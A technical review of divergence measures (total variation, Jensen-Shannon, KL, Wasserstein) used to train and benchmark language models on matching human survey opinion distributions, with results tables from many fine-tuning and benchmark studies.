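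Another problem with sampling is that the term for a single sample can be unbounded even when the divergence is bounded. *DyJR* (2026), which uses a sampled, token-level Jensen-Shannon penalty to keep a reasoning model from losing the variety in its earlier successful answers, warns of this. In its formula, a replayed token that is 100 times as likely under the current model as under the old one contributes a term of about 64 to an average whose true value cannot exceed 1.39 (using natural logarithms and twice the JSD).

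A simpler approach for opinion matching is to sort whole texts by opinion and apply the divergence to the share of texts with each opinion. Every text with opinion k then gets a pseudo-reward based on p_k/q_k, regardless of its length or wording.

### Rewards from groups of samples

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this approach with squared distance, both directions of KL and the JSD, but not with TV. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common policy gradient method that samples a group of texts for each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each text's reward. They estimated q_k by counting the texts in the group that fall into each category.

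In their first experiment, a language model with four billion parameters answered questions with five correct answers, such as "name an ocean". One target distribution gave all five answers equal probability, and another gave two answers zero probability and the other three a third each. The table shows results on new topics when the prompt listed the options. JSD values use natural logarithms, and even a perfect model would score about 0.017 on the even target and 0.008 on the other because of sampling error. An invalid answer is one outside the five options.

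| Training objective | JSD, even target | JSD, target with zeros | Invalid answers, even target | Invalid answers, target with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.090 | 0.200 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 0.147 | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 | 0.185 | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| JSD | 0.072 | 0.191 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Training on JSD did not give the lowest JSD, but it produced few invalid answers. When the prompt did not list the options, a setup closer to open-ended opinion questions, invalid answers rose to between 10% and 24%.

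They also trained the model to solve mathematics and programming problems while using five human or programming languages in set proportions. Reverse KL now had the lowest median JSD in five of six comparisons. When matching the proportions made up 45% of the reward, the mean JSD for the programming target with zeros was 0.0036 under reverse KL, 0.0056 under forward KL, 0.0124 under the JSD and 0.0554 under squared distance (natural logarithms). Median accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than after training on correctness alone.

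Forward KL's good results seem to conflict with those of Go and colleagues. A likely reason is that estimating category shares by counting limits the pseudo-reward. Any category that appears in a group of G texts has an estimated share of at least 1/G, so its pseudo-reward is at most Gp_k − 1, where p_k is its target share. With 32 texts and a target share of 0.2, the maximum is 5.4.

The same limit harms rare opinions. If 2% of people hold a view, a single example among 32 texts makes up 3.1% of the group. The estimated ratio is then below 1, so all four rewards are negative whenever the view appears, even if the model gives it far too rarely. If the view doesn't appear, nothing in the group can directly raise its probability. In some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, a wanted category fell to less than 2% of texts, even though they had first fine-tuned the model to produce all five categories.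 They describe pooling the counts over several prompts, which for opinions would work best with rewordings of the same question.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, analysed two ways of using TV with counts, and both have problems. The first gives every text in a group the same reward, the negative TV between the group's shares and the target. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so every reward becomes zero. The second splits the samples into subgroups and compares their scores. This restores a signal, but for some targets a finite sample favours a model that drops rare answers, much as Frongillo and colleagues found for squared distance. The second method did not reduce the error in Arabi and colleagues' experiments.

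The second method uses TV's pseudo-reward, which depends only on whether an answer is too common or too rare. The method estimates which is true from the other texts in the group. With 64 texts, the upper bound on the probability of getting this wrong is below 1% if the model is off by 20 percentage points, but 73% if it is off by five, so the bound offers little assurance near a match. If the target share is too small for a group to measure, below about 1.6% with 64 texts, the reward does not depend on the target. Training with groups of that size therefore treats a view held by 1% of people the same as one held by 0.1%, and can settle only where the model gives both equally often or has stopped giving at least one.

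Arabi and colleagues therefore trained on squared distance and used TV as the score. Each text's reward was twice the difference between its answer's target share and that answer's share among the other texts. They asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. It gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% afterwards, which is still about eight times the target. Supervised training with cross-entropy on the stated probabilities could also match the target, but it harmed the model's general abilities in their tests.

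GRPO can fail to match the target distribution even with squared distance. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward equal to twice an answer's target share minus its share among the other samples. The average reward over a group is highest when the model matches the target. But repeating an answer also lowers the rewards of the other samples that gave it, and because GRPO scores each sample relative to the group, this raises the repeating sample's own score. With two samples, the penalties for repetition cancel exactly and the model learns to give only the most popular answer.

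They confirmed this on GlobalOpinionQA with a nine-billion-parameter model that answered with a single letter. With two samples per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected version, Team-GRPO, which rewards each sample for the change it makes to the group's mean reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

Larger groups do not fully solve the problem. In the neighbour poll, where the human shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the formula for where GRPO settles gives (0.95, 0.05, 0) with four samples and (0.85, 0.15, 0) with eight. Even with unlimited samples, it gives (0.8, 0.2, 0). The model therefore never gives the prejudiced answer, but it would lose a harmless minority view in the same way. Arabi and colleagues' reward counts repetition twice, which largely avoids this in big groups. With 64 samples, training on that reward settles within a TV of 0.016 of the target if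 the model can represent any distribution.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) found in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that TV and reverse KL gave the best results when models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters learned from ranked responses. But their objective separates preferred responses from less-preferred ones, so this result does not show that TV is good at matching a population's distribution of opinions.

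### Errors in sorting texts into opinions

The languages and coin flips in these experiments are easy for software to identify. Opinions are harder because a text can be ironic, report someone else's view or express two views at once. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the texts that express a harmful opinion and 1% of the texts that don't. If a fraction d of the model's texts express the opinion, the classifier will flag a fraction 0.01 + 0.79d of all the model's texts.

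Suppose also that the target comes from a multiple-choice poll in which 2% of people give the harmful answer. Training will stop when the reported rate is 2%, but the true rate will be about 1.3%. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead, a model that never gave the harmful answer would appear to match the target perfectly. Missed cases cause the opposite error. With no false alarms and half of the cases missed, the model would learn to give the harmful answer 4% of the time.

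If the developer applies the same classifier to people's own texts, and its error rates are the same there as on the model's texts, the errors cancel when the shares match. When the shares differ, the errors still make the measured difference smaller than the real one. The next table shows the penalty for a model that has completely dropped a view held by 2% of people.

| Measure | Correct labels | Labels from the classifier |
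|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| JSD (base 2) | 0.0101 | 0.0026 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.0088 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0202 | 0.0065 |

TV falls by about a fifth and the JSD by about three quarters. False alarms make the missing view look uncommon rather than absent, and the JSD and forward KL penalise complete absence most heavily. TV is the most robust of the four measures here.

Classifier errors also cause the wrong texts to be rewarded. In the example of the lost view, 10% of people hold the view and the model expresses it 0.1% of the time. The classifier's reported rate is about 1.1%, and 93% of the texts it counts do not express the view. Forward KL's pseudo-reward falls from 99 to about 8, while TV's stays at 0.5. Under both divergences, most of the reward goes to mislabeled texts, so training may teach the model to write texts that the classifier mislabels.

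A developer can correct the reported shares by having people label a sample of texts. In this example, the corrected rate is the reported rate minus 0.01, divided by 0.79. But if people check 1,000 texts that do not express the opinion, the estimated false-alarm rate still has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which becomes 0.4 points in the corrected rate. An error of that size matters far more for a view that 2% of people hold than for one that 30% hold. The developer also has to repeat the check during training, because the error rates can change as the model's writing changes.

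## Which losses opinion-matching models have been trained with

Most projects that fine-tune language models on survey data avoid these sampling and classification errors by comparing the model's probabilities for the answer letters with the published share of respondents who chose each answer. Nearly all of them train by minimising KL divergence or cross-entropy, then report a different measure, usually JSD or Wasserstein distance.

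The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability that has to move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. If neighbouring options are one step apart, it is

W = Σ_k |F_p(k) − F_q(k)|

where F_p(k) is the share of people who choose option k or an earlier one, and F_q(k) is the same total for the model. Dividing W by the number of options minus one gives a score from 0 to 1. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distance instead of KL or the JSD because a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" is a smaller error than a shift to "strongly disagree".

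With two options, the normalised Wasserstein distance equals TV, but on longer scales it can be much smaller. If a model moves 8 percentage points from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" on a five-point scale, TV is 0.08 but the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. The Wasserstein penalty is therefore small when a model puts too much probability on a harmful answer at the end of a scale and correspondingly too little on the option next to it.

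### Training on survey shares

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models on the World Values Survey, which covers values and beliefs in more than 60 countries. Each prompt named a country and asked a survey question. The loss was the forward KL divergence from the country's response shares to the model's softmax over the option letters. The training data covered 150 questions in 46 countries, and the test data used new questions, new countries or both.

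The models were scored by 1 − JSD and by earth mover's distance. The reported range of 0 to 1 for the first score fits base-2 logarithms, but JSD could mean either the divergence or its square root. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning raised the average 1 − JSD from 0.613 to 0.823 and cut the earth mover's distance from 0.136 to 0.067. The model scored about 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions.

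Most of this improvement did not depend on the country. With a random country in each test prompt, the fine-tuned model still averaged 0.786 and kept about four fifths of the gain. The model had mainly learned how people answer surveys in general.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss, forward KL, on groups within the United States. They chose it because it penalises a model for giving little probability to an answer that many people choose. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each made up of a group and its answer shares. They trained on Pew surveys and tested on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

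| Average Wasserstein distance on new Pew questions | Best prompt without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Suh and colleagues report a cut of 32% to 46% on these questions, though the averages in the table give 32% to 40%. An even split between the options would score 0.178, and the smallest model was hardly better before training. Resampling the human respondents gives a distance of 0.031, which is roughly the best any model could achieve. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed between 38% and 54% of the gap to that limit for each of the 22 groups in the training data. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend in their results that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07.

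Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter model using cross-entropy on the human shares. On new questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew questions, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo also tried changing only the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the shares more even but cannot change their order. The best single temperature for all questions gave an average distance of 0.17.

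Jo's second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. The answers have no order, so Jo scored them by TV. Average TV on new questions fell by 0.07 to 0.67. The share of questions on which the model gave none of the human answers fell from about 30% to 20%.

In an alternative version of this test, Jo calculated the TV score from the differences over the human answers only, ignoring the probability that the model gave to everything else. A model that never gives a human answer then scores 0.5 instead of 1. Adding an "other" option for the remaining probability would correct this.

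### Training on one respondent at a time

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained on individual answers instead of shares. They fine-tuned four models of two to four billion parameters with cross-entropy on the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer. The researchers then compared the model's probabilities with the group's shares, which gives the following ranges of medians across the 12 combinations of model and survey:

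| Measure | Before training | After training on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.318–0.763 | 0.057–0.109 |
| JSD (natural logarithms) | 0.070–0.381 | 0.003–0.012 |
| Forward KL | 0.285–8.235 | 0.012–0.045 |

All three measures fell in every combination, as the theory of proper losses predicts. The remaining TV is close to what sampling error alone would produce. With 60 respondents, the smallest group in this comparison, even a perfect model would have a TV of about 0.065 on the neighbour poll.

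These shares include people whose answers the models had trained on. Against respondents held out of both training and validation, median TV was 0.187 to 0.282. Some of these held-out groups had only five answers, so sampling error probably explains much of the increase.

A small amount of training could make a model's answers less varied. Before training, two answers from Qwen3.5-2B matched about as often as two people's answers did. Early in training on the General Social Survey, they matched 2.2 times as often as people's. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, the median matching rate for every model and survey stayed within 10% of the human rate. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the difference between the two matching rates is never more than √KL(p||q), so a low enough training loss guarantees that the model's answers match about as often as people's.

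Developers can also train on each respondent's full background and then average the predictions for a larger group. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) shows that the group's forward KL is at most the weighted average of the forward KLs for the individual backgrounds:

KL(Σ w_i p_i || Σ w_i q_i) ≤ Σ w_i KL(p_i||q_i)

Here w_i is the weight of background i in the group, and p_i and q_i are the human and model distributions for that background. The same inequality holds for TV and the JSD, because it follows from a property of all f-divergences. With KL, though, a developer can minimise the right-hand side using only one answer from each person.

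### Small samples and missing answers

A model that perfectly fits a small survey also reproduces its sampling errors. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) therefore draws small samples from five large surveys and compares how closely fine-tuned models and the raw samples match the full surveys, which it treats as the truth. Its method, Distribution Shift Alignment (DSA), first fits the model to the sample's answer shares for each background. It then estimates how answers shift between backgrounds that differ in one respect, such as urban and rural residents, and uses the pattern across many groups to correct its estimates for the smaller ones.

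Both stages use KL, but the printed formulas put the model's distribution first, which makes it reverse KL. According to the text, the first stage follows Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, who use forward KL, so its formula may be an error. The direction matters for small groups because reverse KL needs smoothing whenever nobody in a group's sample chose a given option.

With Qwen3-4B, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD, no logarithm base given) from the full surveys was 0.012 for the raw sample, 0.012 after ordinary KL fine-tuning and 0.009 after DSA. The average Wasserstein distances were 0.135, 0.121 and 0.106. Ordinary fine-tuning was no better than the raw sample by JSD. DSA reached similar accuracy with 53% to 69% less survey data.

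An earlier version of the paper, Huang, Li and Shao (2025), reported KL next to the JSD:

| Survey | KL, raw sample | KL, DSA | JSD, raw sample | JSD, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey, round 11 | 0.309 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| European Social Survey, round 9 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Chinese General Social Survey | 0.229 | 0.055 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| World Values Survey | 0.415 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
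| China Family Panel Studies | 0.223 | 0.115 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

On the Chinese General Social Survey, KL fell by three quarters, while JSD stayed the same to three decimal places. Ordinary KL fine-tuning barely changed either measure from its value in the raw sample.

Rare answers are the likely reason. For small errors, forward KL is about four times the JSD in natural logarithms, but for the raw samples it is 16 to 29 times as large. This suggests that some answers are missing, or nearly missing, from the small groups' samples. DSA can restore those answers because it borrows information from other groups. The exact KL values also depend on how the researchers handled zero shares. The 2026 version reports the Wasserstein distance instead of KL, so its tables no longer show this improvement.

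Suh and colleagues report their main results by group, and Cao and colleagues report theirs by country and question. These averages combine common and rare answers, so they do not show whether a fine-tuned model gives rare, harmful answers too often or too rarely.

### Squared error, rewards and other objectives

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, left the language model unchanged and corrected its output with a regression. They obtained answer distributions from 15 models for 92 questions from three surveys. They fitted the regression by minimising squared error, so that it predicted the human share for each option from the model's share. The score, one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, improved in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3% on average, although the match got worse for some demographic groups. One to ten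 examples could be enough to fit the regression.

The regression corrects an option's share using only the model's share for it, without using the option's text. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives two options 20% each, while people give them 50% and 10%. The regression must give both the same corrected share. If the model gave a harmful answer and a harmless minority view a share of zero each, the regression would raise both equally.

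On the World Values Survey with the basic prompt, nine of the 15 corrected scores in the main table are exactly 80.3 out of 100, across four models. In those cases, the regression had probably learned to give every option the same share regardless of its input.

*Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evi-DA, which uses reinforcement learning. The system retrieves related questions from the World Values Survey, predicts which values each option expresses, and writes out a distribution for the target country. It is rewarded for accurate value predictions, faithful distributions, correct formatting and reduced cultural bias. The abstract does not name the measure used to reward faithful distributions. Evi-DA's JSD was up to 44% lower on average than strong baselines'.

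A bounded measure has fewer drawbacks when each of the model's outputs states a full list of shares. The developer can compute any divergence from the survey directly, and every output earns a reward that reflects all the options, so training can correct a rare opinion's share without the model first having to voice that opinion by chance. But a model that states the right percentages may still answer in different proportions when a user asks for its opinion.

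Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, found a way to use forward KL with free text. They trained models to write about people in 39 occupations, with set proportions for gender, race or sentiment. The model first produces a special token for one category, such as "female", then writes matching text. A forward KL loss trains the model to produce these tokens in the set proportions, and a second loss trains it to write text that agrees with the token. The same design could work for opinions, as long as the text expresses the opinion its token stands for.

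For Qwen2.5-7B, the mean absolute error per category fell from 0.267 to 0.085, compared with 0.135 for ordinary fine-tuning on texts in the target proportions. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, for which ordinary fine-tuning did better when the target was an even gender split.

With K categories, TV is K/2 times the mean absolute error, so the two are equal when there are two categories. Qwen2.5-7B had similar errors on realistic gender shares in the UK (0.093) and on an even split between five races (0.111), but the corresponding TVs are 0.09 and 0.28.

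*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) uses the JSD as a training loss, but without a human target. The loss makes a model's next-word predictions agree across prompts that differ only in a demographic term. The JSD's symmetry suits this task because none of the prompts is the reference. The same loss would be counterproductive for opinion matching because it would remove real differences between groups, and it would be zero whenever all the prompts produced the same shares, whether or not those shares matched human opinion.

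### When the score differs from the loss

It makes sense to train on one measure and report another. Forward KL is better at restoring lost answers and works with single respondents, while the JSD and the Wasserstein distance have a fixed maximum.

The mismatch is harmless if the model can get close to the human shares. As forward KL goes to zero, so do TV, the JSD and the normalised Wasserstein distance, which can never exceed TV. The results of Skobelev and colleagues come close to this case, since training with one loss lowered all the measures.

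On new questions, the errors remain large enough for the measures to rank models differently. Of the seven fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues compared, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen had the best average 1 − JSD, at 0.826. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored slightly lower, at 0.823, but had a clearly better earth mover's distance, 0.067 against Qwen's 0.075.

Different losses can also produce very different results when a model can be adjusted only in limited ways. Suppose a developer can adjust only the temperature and must use the same one for three yes-or-no questions. At a temperature of 1, the model answers yes 2%, 10% and 5% of the time. People answer yes 2%, 10% and 40% of the time, so the model matches them on the first two questions and is far off on the third.

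| Share who say yes | People | Temperature with the lowest average TV (1.0) | Temperature with the lowest average forward KL (1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| Question 2 | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Question 3 | 40% | 5% | 17% |

Minimising TV leaves the temperature unchanged, because any increase adds more error on the first two questions than it removes on the third. Minimising forward KL nearly doubles the temperature, because KL heavily penalises the model for giving a common answer too rarely. Average TV is lower at the unchanged temperature (0.117 versus 0.152), while average forward KL is lower at the raised one (0.089 versus 0.185). Average JSD, in natural logarithms, is also lower at the raised temperature (0.023 versus 0.032).

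If "yes" on the first question expresses open prejudice, the model fitted with KL expresses it more than five times as often as people do, as a side effect of fitting the third question better. The model fitted with TV avoids this but almost never expresses a view that 40% of people hold on the third question. A fine-tuned network is far more flexible than a single temperature, but the same trade-off can arise whenever it treats different questions or groups as alike, as Cao and colleagues' models largely did with countries.

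### Changing only the loss

Among these projects, only Cao and colleagues directly compared losses on survey shares. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with four losses and scored each version by 1 − JSD. The "medium-GDP" countries in the table are a sample from several continents.

| Training loss | Training countries, new questions | African countries, familiar questions | African countries, new questions | Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | Medium-GDP countries, new questions |
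|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.650 | 0.589 | 0.657 | 0.584 |
| Forward KL | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.890 | 0.784 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.746 | 0.809 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.756 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.745 | 0.790 | 0.756 | 0.799 | 0.763 |
| Wasserstein | 0.733 | 0.774 | 0.744 | 0.782 | 0.749 |

Training with forward KL gave the best score on every test set, even though the score was based on the JSD. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly found that training on the JSD did not give the lowest JSD. The gap in score between the models trained with KL and Jensen-Shannon was 0.091 on familiar questions but 0.021 to 0.032 on new ones. The Jensen-Shannon model had therefore learned the training questions less thoroughly, as expected from that loss's weaker gradient on answers to which the model wrongly gives almost no probability.

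However, the cross-entropy row casts doubt on this explanation. Cross-entropy on the survey shares has the same gradient as forward KL, so the two should have given nearly the same results, but they differ by 0.045 on average, almost as much as the 0.052 between KL and Jensen-Shannon. Perhaps the cross-entropy version used a different target, such as a single answer per question, or included the whole vocabulary. If not, the training settings or chance had a large effect. The paper's brief discussion of the comparison does not explain the difference. The table is some evidence that forward KL is a sensible default, but it does not show that the Jensen-Shannon loss is inherently worse.

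TV was not among the four losses. The other systems that learn from survey answers use KL, cross-entropy or squared error, except possibly Evi-DA, whose abstract does not specify the measure. The case for or against training on TV therefore depends on theory and on results from other tasks.

A convincing test would train the same model on the same shares with forward KL, the JSD and TV, using several random seeds. Each loss needs its own learning rate because the gradients differ in size. The test should also include cross-entropy on the shares, since any difference from KL would reveal a problem with the setup. Runs that start with KL and switch to TV or the JSD would help distinguish slow learning from a different final fit.

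Researchers should evaluate every version of the model with every score, on both familiar and new questions. They would also need to report how often people and the model give each rare answer, separating harmful answers from harmless minority views. This would require large probability-based samples, because small ones include too few people who give a rare answer to tell whether one loss reproduces it better than another.

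## How benchmarks turn TV and Jensen-Shannon into a main score

A benchmark reduces thousands of comparisons between a model and a survey to one number. Its designers choose how to get the model's share for each answer, how to measure the distance from the human shares, how to average over questions and groups, and whether to rescale the result. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between two good models, so a score of 0.23 or 41 means little on its own.

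### GlobalOpinionQA and the Jensen-Shannon distance

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. They then averaged the similarity over all questions with answers from that country.

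The similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, so it uses the square root and not the divergence. Their definition does not give a logarithm base. One of their questions shows how much this matters. It asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model, an Anthropic assistant trained partly on human feedback, gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If every other answer counts as a single option, TV is 0.399, and a paper could report the Jensen-Shannon result in any of these ways:

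| Quantity | Natural logarithms | Base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| Distance | 0.378 | 0.454 |
| 1 − divergence | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| 1 − distance | 0.622 | 0.546 |

The same two distributions can have a similarity of 0.86 in one paper and 0.55 in another, so a reader comparing the papers could easily mistake the first model for a much better one.

Later papers use different measures. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) follows Durmus and colleagues in using the Jensen-Shannon distance, on 14 of the dataset's 138 countries. Nie and colleagues give the distance a range of 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which introduced OpinionQA, instead uses 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance as its score, because most of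 its questions have ordered answers.

With the original wording of the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer made its answers more similar to that country's, but translating the questions into the country's main language did not. Comparisons between countries need some care because the surveys did not ask every question in every country, and some questions are harder to match than others.

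*Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses the same dataset and distance, but reports the distance itself, so lower is better. Six small models, each trained on news or social media with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning slant, comment on each question. A larger model then gives one set of token probabilities per comment, and the method takes a weighted average of these sets. With a base version of Llama 2 13B, the average distance fell from 0.329 to 0.274. With the aligned version of ChatGPT, it fell from 0.435 to 0.316. The averages include some increases. For the base Llama model, the distance fell from 0.283 to 0.217 for the United States but rose from 0.274 to 0.296 for Nigeria.

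The paper also applies the distance to MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios with two possible actions. The targets are set by rule, at (1, 0) for clear-cut scenarios and (0.5, 0.5) for ambiguous ones. A model that is off by five percentage points has a distance of 0.13 in a clear-cut scenario but only 0.035 in an ambiguous one (using natural logarithms). TV would be 0.05 in both.

### Three ways to get a model's shares

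Both papers read the shares from token probabilities. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares this method with asking the model to write a string of 30 answers in one reply (e.g. ABBBAABD...) and with asking it to state percentages.

They began with a biased coin and put the probability of heads in the prompt, so the model had nothing to guess. The token probabilities were still far off, while the strings and the stated percentages came much closer. The pattern was similar when models had to match the opinions of particular groups. These are GPT-4's results:

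| How GPT-4 gave its shares | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 |
| String of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |

Giving every option the same share, which uses no information about people, would score 0.363. GPT-4 did much better or much worse than that, depending on the method. The token probabilities scored badly partly because nearly all the probability was on one or two options. Adjusting the temperature helped, but the researchers chose the temperature that best fitted the human shares, which gave that row an advantage over the others.

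*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found the same for every instruction-tuned model it checked, so it used stated percentages for those models. It used token probabilities for base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

Newer models also tend to describe opinion distributions better than they sample from them. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when they stated percentages than when researchers prompted them repeatedly and tallied the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title, and its main experiments drew 200 separate answers per condition from GPT-4o.

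A lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the gap, because a model can miss the target percentages even when the prompt lists them. Arabi and colleagues tested this by drawing 250 answers per question. They report the median "excess" TV, presumably the part that remains after allowing for chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.10 on GlobalOpinionQA and 0.32 on Meister and colleagues' questions about books.

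Asking a model to state percentages is the best way to find out what it knows about a population. But the model may not answer in those proportions, so a high score on stated percentages is evidence of knowledge, not of distributional pluralism. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state percentages and using a separate random sampler to draw answers from them.

How a model's output is processed can affect the score as much as the method does. On the *Family Feud* questions, the mean TV of Jo's fine-tuned model was 0.67 when computed from 100 generated answers, but 0.45 when computed from raw probabilities over the human answers alone.

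### Reading a mean TV

Meister and colleagues' main score is TV averaged over questions, groups, three datasets and two kinds of prompt. One kind names the group. The other adds the group's real answers to five similar questions. Meister and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference in April 2025, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. A few reference points make the scale readable:

| Source of the shares | Mean TV |
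|---|---|
| Exact match with the survey | 0 |
| 30 random draws from the human shares | 0.115 |
| Best model (Claude 3 Opus, stated percentages) | 0.226 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.363 |
| Everything on the most popular human answer | 0.712 |

On average, 22.6% of the best model's stated probability would have to move to a different option to match the human distribution. Always giving the most popular answer scores very badly, even though it requires knowing which answer is most popular. The researchers chose questions on which groups or countries disagree, so the same models might score better on a random selection of questions.

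The second row is the error from using only 30 draws, which affects the strings of 30 answers but not the stated percentages. Subtracting 0.115 from GPT-4's 0.278 would overcorrect, because sampling error adds much less to TV when the model is already far from the target.

The average covers three quite different datasets. The figures below average the two kinds of prompt and use stated percentages:

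| | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | Book opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.223 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.192 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.279 | 0.228 |

Both models are far better than equal shares on the first two datasets but slightly worse on the third, in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. Their ratings were fairly evenly spread. When the prompt only named a group, no model beat equal shares on the books. Claude 3 Opus did better with no group in the prompt (0.210) than when told to answer as a group (0.285), partly because the models exaggerated how much Democrats like to read.

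The book dataset also leaves little room for improvement, because each group gave only about 18 ratings per book. Scaling up the error from 30 draws suggests that a model with the true population shares would still score about 0.15. The best result on this dataset, 0.207, is only 7% better than equal shares, but that is about a fifth of the possible improvement.

### SimBench's scale from 0 to 100

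SimBench combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and economic choices. Its main score puts TV on a scale where equal shares get 0 and a perfect match gets 100. With P for the human shares, Q for the model's and U for equal shares, the basic formula is

S = 100 (1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U))

This formula can give absurd results when applied to single questions. In the democracy question, the American shares are close to even, so TV(P, U) is only 0.088 and the model would score −353. If people split exactly evenly, the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide each question's TV by the average TV(P, U) for its whole dataset. With a dataset average of 0.335, for example, the model would score −19 on the democracy question.

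When Hu and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 34.52. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Hu and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026.

A score of 40.80 means roughly that the model's error is 59% as large as the error from predicting equal shares. The score compares two distances from the human shares and does not measure how far the model is from equal shares. Hu and colleagues therefore cannot conclude from it that the model's predictions remain closer to equal shares than to the human answers.

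The score also cannot be calculated from average TV. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mean TV was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for equal shares. Putting these averages into the formula gives 45. The published score is lower because the model's TV is divided by the equal-shares TV within each dataset, which gives more weight to errors on datasets where people's answers are spread out.

Whether scores are rescaled before or after averaging can even change which model ranks first. In Meister and colleagues' results, rescaling the overall averages gives Claude 3 Opus 38 and GPT-4 37. Rescaling each dataset first and then averaging gives Claude 3 Opus 30 and GPT-4 31, because the book dataset then counts more. The models are too close for either ranking to be convincing, but the choice of formula changes both scores by several times the gap between them.

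SimBench also found that instruction-tuned models scored up to 40 points higher than base models on questions where people largely agree, and lower where opinion is most divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning making models concentrate on one answer. They may well be right, but SimBench used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

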